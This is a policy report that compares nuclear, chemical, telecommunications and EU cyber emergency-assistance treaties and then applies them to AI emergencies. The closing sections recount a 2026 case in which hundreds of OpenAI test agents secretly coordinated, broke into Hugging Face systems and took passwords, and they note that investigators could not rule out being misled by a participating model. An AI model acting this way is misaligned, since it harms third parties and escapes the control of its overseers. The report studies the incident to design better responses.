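Even the first contact may be slow. According to the IAEA, only 42% of emergency contact points confirmed a test message in 2024, down from 51% the year before. The tests covered the secure website, email, fax and similar channels. Some of the other contact points may have read the message without replying, and states that have registered teams may do better than average. But a request can't produce an offer if nobody reads it, so the confirmation rate may be a better guide to real delays than the number of states in an exercise.

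#### Rehearsed offers and deployed teams

Offering help is easier in an exercise than in a real emergency. Officials don't have to take a burns specialist away from other patients, charter an aircraft or ask a finance minister for money. Nobody will sue the team, because it isn't deployed. The date is known in advance, so the right people can be at their desks, whereas a real request may come on a public holiday, when the only qualified pilot is abroad.

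The states that take part in exercises are those willing to spend three days practising, so they are likely to perform better than a state the IAEA calls without warning. If an offer takes two days in an exercise, a real one could well take longer. A failure in an exercise is more informative than a success, since an office that can't write an offer in a rehearsal is unlikely to manage it in an emergency.

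Exercises with real teams provide better evidence because they test fieldwork that an exchange of forms cannot. In Las Vegas, experts first had to search a stadium and an athletes' village for radioactive sources before an imaginary sports event. After a mock explosion, they worked out which areas to evacuate. They then surveyed three kilometres of a crowded tourist street without causing alarm and identified the one person carrying a source. On the last day, they found every source hidden in a 35,000-seat stadium and a large car park.

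In October 2023, eight countries and the IAEA sent teams to Romania for an exercise. The IAEA wrote that the teams surveyed the area from the air in the first hours after the simulated release of radioactive material had stopped, and that such help must often be deployed "within a matter of hours". The exercise doesn't show that help can be deployed that quickly, because the teams with aircraft must have set out before the simulated accident began.

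Romania, which hosted the large exercise of June 2025, invited eight countries to send teams, and officials held six preparatory meetings in 2024. Afterwards the IAEA reported to its members that teams from eight countries, including Israel, had practised monitoring. Its public account lists seven countries and leaves out Israel, as does the account from VATESI, the Lithuanian nuclear regulator. While the field teams worked, laboratories in Lithuania analysed samples from the IAEA, which is a realistic test of external based support.

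In the Forsmark exercise, a team reached Sweden in the week after the request, no faster than the teams that went to Panama, Georgia and Peru. The organisers had chosen when the team would travel, so the dates are not evidence that RANET had become slower.

These field exercises also differ from most real missions because they concentrate on measuring radiation and finding sources, while governments have mostly asked for medical help. A better test of speed would be to call registered doctors and burns units without notice and ask how soon the doctors could leave and the units could admit a patient. This would cost little because nobody would have to travel.

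#### The 2013 exercise and the 2016 questionnaire

Morocco hosted a ConvEx-3 exercise in November 2013, the first to include a dirty bomb, a device that spreads radioactive material. The exercise mainly aimed to evaluate the response to a deliberate radiological emergency, so foreign assistance was only one part of it. When the IAEA later revised the RANET manual, it drew on lessons from the exercise and on a questionnaire it sent to members in 2016.

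A questionnaire can reveal problems that an exercise misses. An official who makes a generous offer in a simulation might admit in writing that the ministry has no budget for sending a team. But the answers describe what officials expect to do, and people are often too optimistic about how fast their own office works. A survey of members also leaves out the two thirds of parties that have not registered, whose reasons for not joining would be at least as useful.

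The IAEA is revising the manual again. It is reviewing the sample assistance action plans because of recent requests for equipment, with help from the states that sent teams to the 2025 exercise. These requests presumably include Ukraine's, so actual use of the network is now changing its rules too.

### Little need or reluctance to ask

The simplest explanation for the low number of missions is that few emergencies exceed a country's own means. Most recorded events are minor, and the IAEA contacted or otherwise responded to governments about only one in six. Training may also have reduced the need for help. In 2019, the agency held 55 training events for 1,368 people from 133 states. A regulator who has learned to recover a radioactive source no longer needs a foreign team to do it, so a fall in missions could mean that the training is working.

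Other evidence suggests that some governments are reluctant to ask for help. Peru waited 69 days after the Ventanilla accident, Panama waited two months, and Japan never invoked the treaty. Ministers may worry about the cost, embarrassment, or foreigners reporting on their hospitals.

The countries known to have asked also don't fit the first explanation perfectly. If need alone decided who asks, the poorest countries should appear often, since they have the fewest specialists. Of the eight countries named above as receiving missions since 2010, only Cambodia is on the United Nations' list of least developed countries. This is only weak evidence of reluctance, because very poor countries also have fewer radiotherapy machines and less industrial radiography, and the purpose and destination of many missions are not public.

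Lebanon is a counterexample to both explanations because it had the means to take measurements and was not too proud to ask someone to check them.

The low count could also have two other explanations. A government may get foreign help without the IAEA, as Bulgaria may have done when its patients went to Paris in 2011. Or doctors may never recognise a radiation injury, so nobody knows to ask for help. If a doctor mistakes the injury for an allergy, for example, a quick offer or a cheaper mission would not help the patient.

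Missions are probably rare mainly because countries could handle most of the 3,242 events themselves. Reluctance to ask for help matters for the small number of serious injuries, where the published cases show delays of weeks. Even if reluctance had prevented as many missions as took place, only about three a year would have been needed. The argument for making it easier to ask therefore depends on what happens to a few patients.

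To tell whether the number of missions reflects little unmet need or governments' reluctance to ask for help, a researcher would need a list of serious accidents that includes those without a mission. The list would have to show when doctors recognised each injury, whether the country had specialists, whom the government asked for help and what help came. If there is little unmet need, the list should show that most patients who stayed in their own country could be treated there. If governments are reluctant, it should show that some patients saw specialists late or not at all, even though officials knew how serious the injuries were.

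Part of this list already exists. The IAEA publishes the severity ratings that governments give to events, and governments submitted 22 through its secure website in the year to mid-2025. One person could check that many by hand. Specialised hospitals could add how many foreign radiation patients they admit each year and how many of them come through the IAEA, without naming anyone. That would show how much help is arranged without the agency.

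The IAEA could also offer its good offices whenever it hears of a suspected serious injury, and record the date and the answer. If many governments accepted within a day or two, as Peru did, that would suggest they had needed help but hesitated to ask. If most replied that their own hospitals were treating the patients, and the patients recovered well, the low number of missions would be much less worrying.

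## How chemical, telecommunications and cyber assistance arrangements deal with the same problems

Uncertainty about who pays, gaps in legal protection and long waits have come up in nuclear assistance. The rules for chemical attacks, disaster telecommunications and cyberattacks suggest that states lending gas masks, satellite phones or computer specialists face similar problems, though each set of rules handles them differently. Radiation may explain some of the difficulty with nuclear assistance, since it frightens people and few doctors can treat the injuries it causes, but it is probably not the main reason.

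### Chemical weapons: everyone has to pledge something

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, possession and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees it. The convention's *Article X*, on emergency help, requires every party to promise assistance through the OPCW in at least one of three ways. A party can pay into a voluntary fund, sign an agreement with the OPCW to supply help on demand, or declare what it might provide if the OPCW appeals for help. A party that later cannot provide what it declared still has a duty to help.

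This is a firmer commitment than in the Assistance Convention, under which a party with little to lend may register nothing. But Article X sets no minimum payment, so a government can comply with a token contribution to the fund. The declarations may also be hard to compare, because the standard format the parties adopted is voluntary, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. RANET's register, by contrast, has 46 defined capabilities.

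The help consists mainly of detectors, protective equipment, decontamination supplies, antidotes and medical treatments, and advice on using them. A party may request help if it believes that someone has used chemical weapons against it, or has used riot control agents such as tear gas against it as a method of warfare. It may also request help if another state's prohibited activities threaten it. A leak at a chemical plant would not qualify, even if it injured many people.

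Unlike the nuclear treaty, Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a timetable. The OPCW's Director-General must immediately forward a request to the 41-state Executive Council, all the parties, and those that have volunteered to send emergency help. There is also a 12-hour limit, but the wording is ambiguous about whether it applies to forwarding the request or to sending the help. The Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and complete it within 72. The council then has 24 hours to meet and another 24 to decide, by simple majority, whether the OPCW should provide further help.

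If the 72 hours run from the start of the investigation, the council's decision could come six days after the request. If they run from the request, it could come after five. The Director-General can also extend the investigation more than once, by up to 72 hours each time. The nuclear teams that went to Panama, Georgia and Peru had no deadline but arrived within five days of the request, although an official who compared only the two texts would probably have expected chemical assistance to be faster.

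The investigation takes time because a state that requests chemical help is usually also accusing someone of a grave crime, such as a nerve gas attack, and the other parties will want evidence before they act together. The IAEA can start looking for a team much sooner when a hospital has three scrap workers with radiation burns, because nobody is being accused.

Article X also allows faster action when there is sufficient proof of victims and immediate action is indispensable. The Director-General must then take emergency measures without waiting for the council, using resources the parties have set aside for emergencies. The IAEA can similarly pay for the start of a mission. In both cases, the speed of the response depends on how much money is available at the time.

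Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention has no rules on repayment, on immunity for national teams, or on who pays if a helper injures someone. Other parts of the convention protect the OPCW's own staff, but a separate agreement would have to protect a doctor lent by a government. The gap may matter less than in the nuclear case, because supplying gas masks is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than sending a surgeon.

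Ukraine has asked for help under Article X since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and it has received detection equipment and training. Like the IAEA's deliveries of dosimeters and generators, this is useful long-term support rather than an emergency response, so it is a poor test of whether the Director-General and the council can meet their deadlines after a sudden attack. Parties may also help each other directly, so a count of requests to the OPCW would be incomplete in the same way as a count of requests to the IAEA.

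### Telecommunications: settling the price and the paperwork first

After an earthquake, relief teams often bring satellite terminals and radios because the local network has failed. Customs officers may hold the equipment because it has no import permit, and the telecommunications regulator may not have licensed the radios or their frequencies. *Tampere Convention*, a page from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, says such rules make it extremely difficult to bring in equipment and use it quickly.

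Governments adopted a treaty on this problem, the Tampere Convention, in Finland in June 1998. It took effect more than six years later, on 8 January 2005, whereas the Assistance Convention, adopted after Chernobyl, took effect in five months. The ITU page lists 49 ratifications, presumably a later total, since the treaty needed 30 to take effect. According to ITU's *How to become a party or be bound by the Tampere Convention* (2025), any member of the United Nations or ITU may join, so about three quarters of those eligible have not.

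Under the *Tampere Convention*, a state can request telecommunications help from another party directly or through the United Nations Emergency Relief Coordinator, whom ITU's *How to ratify the Tampere Convention* names as the treaty's operational coordinator. As with nuclear help, a party must reply promptly but may decline, and the requesting state stays in control on its own territory. The convention also recognises that a state may ask for help from aid organisations and companies, which own much of the equipment.

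#### Fees

The two treaties differ most clearly on payment. Under Tampere, a helper that wants to be paid must say so in writing before it provides the help. It must also state the amount or how it will be calculated, which it can do by referring to a published price list. The requesting state owes nothing unless it has agreed to these terms. To shorten negotiations, the treaty requires the operational coordinator to prepare a model payment agreement.

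The nuclear treaty has no rule for an offer that does not mention money. Under the Tampere Convention, such an offer means that the help is free. This protects the requesting state, but it could slow down a helper that does not yet know its costs. A daily rate for a satellite terminal is easy to publish, but the price of treating a radiation burn is much harder to predict. A hospital could at least offer a daily rate and a ceiling.

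#### Immunities and equipment

Tampere's immunities closely resemble those in the nuclear treaty. They cover arrest, lawsuits over the help, taxes, and seizure of equipment, and apply only to helpers the requesting state has accepted. But the requesting state has to grant them only "to the extent permitted by its national law", so a country whose law does not allow immunity for foreign technicians can join without making any declaration and still be required to give them very little protection.

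This wording makes it easier for states to join but harder for a helper to know its legal position. A lawyer can look up Peru's nuclear declaration in a few minutes, but would have to study a Tampere party's criminal, tax and customs law to find out what that party has promised. Tampere also has no counterpart to the nuclear rule that makes the requesting state take over claims against a helper, so an aid organisation would need insurance for damage such as a radio mast falling on a house.

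ITU's *The Tampere Convention* treats Article 9, on regulatory barriers, as the core of the convention. Parties are to reduce restrictions on importing equipment, moving the people who operate it, and using radio frequencies. The article suggests approving equipment before a disaster, recognising another country's licences, or temporarily waiving the rules, among other methods. A country requesting help must also state what it has done about barriers and immunities, so the helper learns of any problem at the start.

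The measures in Article 9 of the Tampere Convention are sensible, and most would also work for radiation detectors. Under RANET, the assisting state is expected to solve much of the customs problem by obtaining an ATA Carnet. Tampere gives more of the work to the country that will need the equipment, which is the only one that can change its import rules. However, Article 9 applies only "when possible" and in line with national law, so a party can leave its rules unchanged without clearly breaking the treaty.

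There seems to be no public count of requests under Tampere, and such a count would not measure the treaty's main benefit. If a country exempts relief radios from licensing because of the treaty, every later relief team benefits without anyone requesting help under it. Comparing how long customs held equipment after similar disasters in countries that have joined the treaty and countries that haven't would be more useful. Some details of the procedure still needed explaining after the treaty took effect, and ITU's *Annotated Text of Selected Articles of the Tampere Convention* (2007) has commentaries on coordination, ending assistance and the inventory of available help.

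### Cyberattacks: private firms on retainer

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve works quite differently, because its responders are companies the European Union (EU) has hired in advance. The *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) created it to help with serious cyberattacks and other major computer failures. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it and signs the contracts. A firm has to show, among other things, that its staff are competent and that it can start work at short notice. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, every firm has also passed a check on who owns and controls it.

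#### Who may ask and who decides

If ransomware shuts down a hospital's network in an EU country, the hospital cannot itself request help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. The national cyber crisis authority or the government's incident response team must send the request through the country's single point of contact. The request describes the damage, the risk to other countries, the help needed and the steps already taken. The country must first have taken all appropriate measures of its own, so the Reserve is meant to supplement national efforts.

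ENISA must reply within 48 hours, a much more precise deadline than the nuclear treaty's "promptly". The deadline does not cover the arrival of engineers, and a refusal would meet it. If several countries ask at once, ENISA and the European Commission, the EU's executive, weigh the severity of each incident, the kind of organisation affected and the risk of the incident spreading. If there is a tie, EU members have priority over other countries.

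A country outside the EU faces more steps. It needs an agreement that links it to the EU's digital funding programme and covers the Reserve, and it must report on its preparedness. The Commission then assesses whether helping the country fits the EU's policy towards it. Support also needs authorisation from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. The Council can authorise support for up to a year at a time and normally decides within eight weeks of the Commission's proposal. The Commission then assesses each request, and the 48-hour limit does not apply.

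For Moldova, the Council acted faster than that. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2025) is dated 24 June, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1458* (2025) followed 20 days later. Pisonero Hernández's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* gives 18 May 2026 as the date of the draft decision for Ukraine. Ukraine could use the Reserve by 15 June, according to the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026).

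Authorisation takes three or four weeks, which is quick for a decision by 27 governments but too slow to help a hospital that has already lost its network. A country therefore has to be authorised before an attack, and the authorisation has to be renewed every year. The European Commission proposed Moldova's next authorisation on 12 June 2026, about a month before the first was due to expire (*Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision*, 2026). The IAEA, by contrast, has to respond to a request from any member state, including those whose governments other members dislike.

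#### Money and liability

The EU pays the firms, so a member state does not have to find a donor or agree on a price during an attack. The European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025) puts the Commission's contribution at €36 million from the Digital Europe Programme. ENISA places this sum in the programme's work plan for 2025 to 2027, which averages about €12 million a year. The European Parliament's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) gives an earlier estimate of about €44.5 million for the part of the budget that would fund the Reserve.

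A retainer costs money even in a year without a serious attack. The act partly solves this by letting countries exchange unused hours for related work such as exercises and training. RANET members have no such option if nobody calls their teams, which gives a laboratory with three specialists a reason not to register.

The act does not give engineers immunity from arrest or lawsuits. Instead, each firm signs an agreement with the authority it is helping, and that agreement must set out who is liable for what. ENISA prepares templates after consulting the member states. The organisation under attack can also sign. If an engineer accidentally destroyed the patient records of a hospital that had not signed, the hospital could not make a contractual claim against the Commission, ENISA or the national authority. It would probably have to sue the firm under national law.

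Under the nuclear treaty, the country receiving help bears most of this risk. Here much of it can stay with the helper, which can include the cost of insurance in its price. A ministry that lends a doctor free of charge cannot do this. The method also avoids the question that troubled the German doctor in Peru, because nobody has to take away a patient's right to sue or bind a prosecutor. But it does not protect against a criminal investigation, a risk that a firm may have to accept to do business in that country.

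Besides using firms, the act provides grants for one EU country to send technical help to another. The grants can cover up to 100% of eligible costs. In justified cases, these include costs incurred before the application, so a government can send help before it applies. The grants resemble the fund that the IAEA wanted after the Chilca accident.

#### The first requests

According to ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026), the agency helped with four incidents in 2025, three under an older programme and one under the Reserve. The Reserve became fully operational only at the beginning of 2026, by which time all 27 EU members and Moldova had access to the firms. Preventive work was far more common than emergency help in 2025, with 129 preparedness services, including 75 tests in which specialists tried to break into a client's systems.

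Users gave the incident support a perfect score of 5.0, but this is based on at most four incidents, so it mainly shows that nobody had a serious complaint. ENISA does not report how many hours passed between request and reply or between reply and the start of work.

ENISA used an exceptional procedure to negotiate contracts in advance with firms that would help Moldova and Ukraine. Moldova needed help in connection with its September 2025 elections, and ENISA judged that the normal time limits for public contracts, together with the ownership checks, would take too long. Although ENISA called both countries' need extremely urgent, Ukraine could not request help until the Council authorised support for it the following year, so a signed contract was of little use to Ukraine before then.

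Moldova has also received government experts. L24's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team (CRRT) concludes deployment* describes specialists from eight EU countries who went to Chisinau during an election, tested government systems and watched for attacks. They came through a defence cooperation scheme separate from the Reserve. A country may want both kinds of help, since it might let an ally's officials see networks that it would not open to a company.

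In November 2026 Moldova's prime minister told Euronews (2026) that the government suspected that a state was behind a major cyberattack. An attack like this would be a good test of the Reserve, but outsiders may not learn whether Moldova used it. ENISA told Pisonero Hernández that it could not disclose details of the services or their users. Victims understandably do not want to reveal which of their systems are weak, but this confidentiality creates the same problem for researchers as the IAEA's unpublished mission reports.

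In a 2026 exercise, participants had to follow ENISA's steps for requesting support while simulated attacks stopped ports and trains, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. Like the IAEA's exercises, this can test whether officials know which form to send, but not whether the firms would have enough engineers if the same attack also hit their private customers. A reactor accident could lead to a similar shortage if neighbouring countries kept their radiation teams at home.

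### The four arrangements compared

| | Nuclear: Assistance Convention and RANET | Chemical: Article X | Telecommunications: Tampere | Cyber: EU Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to help | States must reply promptly but may decline | States must make at least one kind of pledge | States must reply promptly but may decline | Firms must deliver what their contracts require; ENISA may refuse a request |
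| Who pays | The helper, or the requesting state if the helper wants repayment | Voluntary fund and helping states; no rule on repayment | The helper, or the requesting state at a price agreed in writing | EU budget |
| Legal protection for helpers | Immunities and protection from claims, but 26 of 127 states have rejected at least one outright | None in Article X for national teams | Immunities as far as national law allows; no protection from claims | Liability terms in each agreement; no immunities |
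| Deadline for a decision | None | Five or six days, with extensions; emergency measures can start sooner | None | 48 hours for EU members; no fixed limit for others |
| Public or private teams | Mostly public | Mostly public | Public bodies, aid organisations and companies | Private firms |
| Recorded uses | 23 missions from 2005 to 2020 | Ukraine since 2022; total unclear | No public count | One incident in 2025, and three under the older programme |

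Cost, legal protection and delay are also problems in chemical, telecommunications and cyber assistance. All three arrangements address cost, and they try to limit delay by setting deadlines, removing import barriers or preparing standard agreements. The causes of delay differ. In the chemical case the parties want proof, in telecommunications the equipment is held up at the border, and in the cyber assistance to Moldova and Ukraine the slow steps were procurement and political approval.

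The Tampere Convention is weaker evidence of shared problems than it looks, because its drafters very probably borrowed from the nuclear treaty. Both treaties require a state to specify the "scope and type" of help it needs, and both list nearly the same immunities in nearly the same order. The overlap may show only that diplomats reuse text that governments have already accepted. The EU's act is better evidence because its drafters started from contracts and still had to settle who would pay for damage.

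### Which differences go with faster or more frequent help

The Reserve and its predecessor are used most often for their size. They were used for four incidents among 28 countries in 2025, or one for every seven countries. The IAEA averages 1.4 missions a year among the 127 states in the nuclear treaty, or about one for every 90 states. Unlike the nuclear arrangement, the cyber arrangement also has money set aside, responders under contract and a deadline for replying. These features may lead countries to ask more often, but this comparison is not enough to establish that.

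They may help, but a simpler explanation is that serious cyberattacks are much more common than severe radiation injuries. Engineers can also do much of their work remotely, without needing visas or lead containers. And EU members share a budget, a court and decades of cooperation, which Peru and France do not. Any of these could explain the difference in use even if the Reserve had been designed exactly like RANET.

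The evidence on speed is even weaker. The Reserve has the shortest deadline but no published response times. The nuclear arrangement has no deadline, but several of its missions arrived within days. Tampere has neither a deadline nor a record of response times. The only reasonably well supported pattern is that decisions made before an emergency cannot delay the response to it. Moldova's authorisation took 20 days and the Chilca worker's funding took two days, and settling both beforehand would have avoided those delays.

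Four cases are too few to separate the effects of six differences, especially since no two arrangements differ in only one of them. One of the four has a single recorded incident, and another has no count. Governments may also build stronger arrangements where they already expect to need help often or trust each other, in which case frequent requests would be a cause of the design rather than a result of it.

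Comparisons within the EU would be more convincing. The same 27 countries can use private firms through the Reserve or receive public teams supported by grants, so a researcher could compare how quickly the firms and teams start work after similar attacks. The Commission must report by 5 February 2027 on how well the act is working, including the use of the Reserve. If it publishes the times from request to reply and from reply to the start of work, even without naming countries, those times will be better evidence on retainers than anything the four treaties and laws provide.

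The IAEA could try a small version without waiting for that report. It could pay one burns unit and one blood laboratory a yearly fee to accept a set number of foreign patients and samples, with the price and liability terms agreed in advance. In a quiet year, the unit and the laboratory could spend the spare time training doctors from countries without such specialists. This would not help with a damaged reactor, for which few companies keep spare experts, but most missions whose purpose is known have been medical.

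## Technical help between states in an AI emergency

An AI emergency is an event, caused by an AI system or by people using one, that needs urgent action and may exceed one state's means. For example, AI agents (programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own) might break into a country's hospital networks faster than its specialists could remove them. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve could help some countries then, but most of the world has nothing like it. Most proposals by governments and researchers since 2025 would have states warn each other about AI incidents, but very few deal with what one state would lend another.

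### What the proposals would have states do

Nine governments and nine AI companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments include France, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not the United States or China, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share information and supported rapid alerts and a common way of classifying incidents. They saw value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with anything more practical. They also mentioned the international network of national AI institutes, which would work to make test methods and results easier to compare.

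Speakers at a United Nations Security Council meeting in September had asked for much the same. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about new threats. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, called for independent testing of new systems and clear monitoring and reporting of incidents.

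The United States has proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two countries' presidents met in Washington the same month but reached no formal AI agreement. Researchers had already suggested a similar channel in IAPS's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, and they thought it relatively achievable because it requires so little.

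Research institutes have proposed further measures. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments draft treaties before a crisis and give their AI safety institutes a formal role in responding to one. It also suggests that a UN office write procedures for cross-border incidents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers, institutes and governments improve international coordination. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work covers what to do once a system is outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing it.

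Other plans are national. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes rules for AI providers in the United States.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest thing to a trigger for assistance. It has eight questions about an incident, such as whether AI caused it, how severe the harm is and whether containing it requires other countries. The answers determine whether the incident is classed as "escalate" (states have to coordinate), "alert" (a country may need information or support for its own capacity) or "discard" (no international response is necessary). Of the ten incidents tested, five came out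 as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

Several of these works draw on nuclear history, though not on nuclear assistance. Wilkinson and colleagues treat Chernobyl as a crisis that produced international safety norms, the American proposal borrows from domestic reporting rules for nuclear plants, and Gomez and colleagues cite a 1986 IAEA text as a precedent for deciding when to escalate. None of them seems to suggest the Assistance Convention or RANET as a model. Applying the experience of nuclear assistance to AI is therefore this report's inference from the cases in the preceding sections.

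### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In its technical report, OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

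Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It announced the intrusion three days later, still not knowing whose model was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company called in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. Its staff used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on the company's own computers. This also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company.

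OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these passwords and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. Each company held part of the evidence, but they did not combine it until a week after the agents lost access.

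| Help needed | Who could provide it | When it was available |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the attack | Hugging Face | By 16 July |
| An AI model willing to analyse them | Hugging Face, using a downloaded model | By 16 July |
| Forensic specialists | Private firms, including CrowdStrike for OpenAI | By 16 July for Hugging Face; early in OpenAI's response |
| The identity of the models | OpenAI | 20 July |
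| The power to stop the agents | OpenAI | From 19 July; it shut down the last version of the main model's family on 29 July |
| The agents' own records and reasoning | OpenAI | For outside investigators, from 29 July |
| Independent investigators | METR and Redwood Research | From 29 July |

Most of the table involves private organisations. The only public bodies in Hugging Face's account are law enforcement agencies, and OpenAI's account of its initial response names lawyers, CrowdStrike and the two research groups. Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion on its own systems without OpenAI, but it couldn't find out by itself whose agents were responsible and had no way to switch them off.

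OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test, and the people on call advised that they did not have to end it. After a second alert, OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July, but it resumed testing two days later. On 19 July, by contrast, responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may decide to pause or end such activity.

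#### What the outside investigators could see

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. On their first two visits they had about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They noted that this set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them almost 1,200 records, some of which they had already seen. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

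OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they were to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the official start as 26 June but examined almost nothing from before 7 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published and one added at OpenAI's request. The investigators could not look into the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or question the main model, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR wrote that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

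Three people could not read all the material, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledged it could not rule out that the model had misled them. They might have done better with a trusted model from another company, but sending the records there would have disclosed OpenAI's secrets to a competitor.

The investigators' work is good evidence that outsiders can help in an AI incident, since they reconstructed in detail how the agents cooperated. But they were on friendly terms with OpenAI and accepted limits that a foreign government might not accept. METR admitted that while drafting it had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in again.

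### The same incident with a border in between

Both companies are American. Suppose instead that Hugging Face were a purely French company, and that France and the United States belonged to an AI treaty with the same rules as the Assistance Convention and a register like RANET.

Hugging Face would have had to persuade a French competent authority, probably the national cybersecurity agency, to request help on its behalf. The agency could have asked for forensic specialists on 13 July, but Hugging Face already had some. The agency could not have asked the US government for OpenAI's records, because nobody in France knew that OpenAI was involved.

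The office receiving the request would then have checked that this was an AI emergency. The agents had taken passwords and some internal data, but they had injured nobody. California's law, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, sets its main thresholds at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But under their own framework, a developer's loss of control leads straight to "escalate", even if nobody has yet been harmed. Only OpenAI could have known that it had lost control, and it did not realise this in time.

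An alert to other countries might have been the most useful step, but a RANET request goes only to states that have registered the right capability or that the requesting state has named. An alert that also reached AI developers, with the addresses from Hugging Face's records, might have led OpenAI to its own agents days earlier. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the OpenAI address, so the estimate of days is a guess. A general announcement was not enough, because OpenAI knew of the intrusion by 17 July and still failed to connect it to its own agents.

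The United States would then have had to offer help. RANET lets a government register a private firm's equipment after certifying it, but the American government had neither the agents' records nor the means to stop the agents. It would have needed OpenAI to cooperate, and the treaty would not have obliged the company to do so.

Finally, a nuclear team goes to the country that asked for help, which directs its work. Here the investigators would have had to go to the United States, where France has no authority, because the most important evidence was on OpenAI's computers there. A treaty for such cases would need a rule for when a state wants to send its own or neutral experts into a foreign company. The Assistance Convention has no such rule because the countries that ask for help under it do not need to inspect the institutions that provide it, such as the hospital that sends a burns specialist.

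### Who pays when a company caused the harm

Under the Assistance Convention, either the helper or the country receiving help pays. In the French version of the incident, France could therefore have had to pay for the cleanup after an American company's test. Separate treaties make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for the damage it causes, but there is no equivalent for AI. In Paris, the governments recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but did not agree on a rule.

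The real incident also left the question open. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and it predicts that the case will raise questions about liability. Neither company's account gives the total cost of the response, but part of it is known. METR charged no fee and used about $400,000 worth of free computing in six days. A few flights and hotel rooms would cost far less, so a fund that covered only AI responders' travel would not cover the larger expense.

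Making the developer pay is fair, but someone else has to pay first and claim the money back, because help in the first week can't wait until the culprit is found. Nobody knew which company to charge until 20 July. If criminals had used a model that anyone can download, there might never have been a company to charge.

Such a claim could also discourage honesty. A company that expects a large bill has a reason to check its records slowly, whereas OpenAI disclosed the link the day after seeing it. All developers could instead pay into a fund in advance, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use. The fund would pay for the first weeks regardless of fault, and the courts could deal with the rest. Careful companies would fairly object that they were subsidising careless ones, though contributions could rise for a company whose systems had caused earlier incidents.

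A further difficulty, which hardly arises in the nuclear cases, is that the company that caused the harm may influence what investigators examine if it pays them. METR reduced this risk by refusing a fee but did not remove it, because OpenAI still supplied the computing and data and set the dates.

### What would protect the responders

The German doctor in Peru worried about arrest and a patient's lawsuit, but an AI responder might worry more about the information they would see. The records of an attack can contain personal data about thousands of people, stolen passwords and a company's trade secrets. A responder who works with the developer may also see model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

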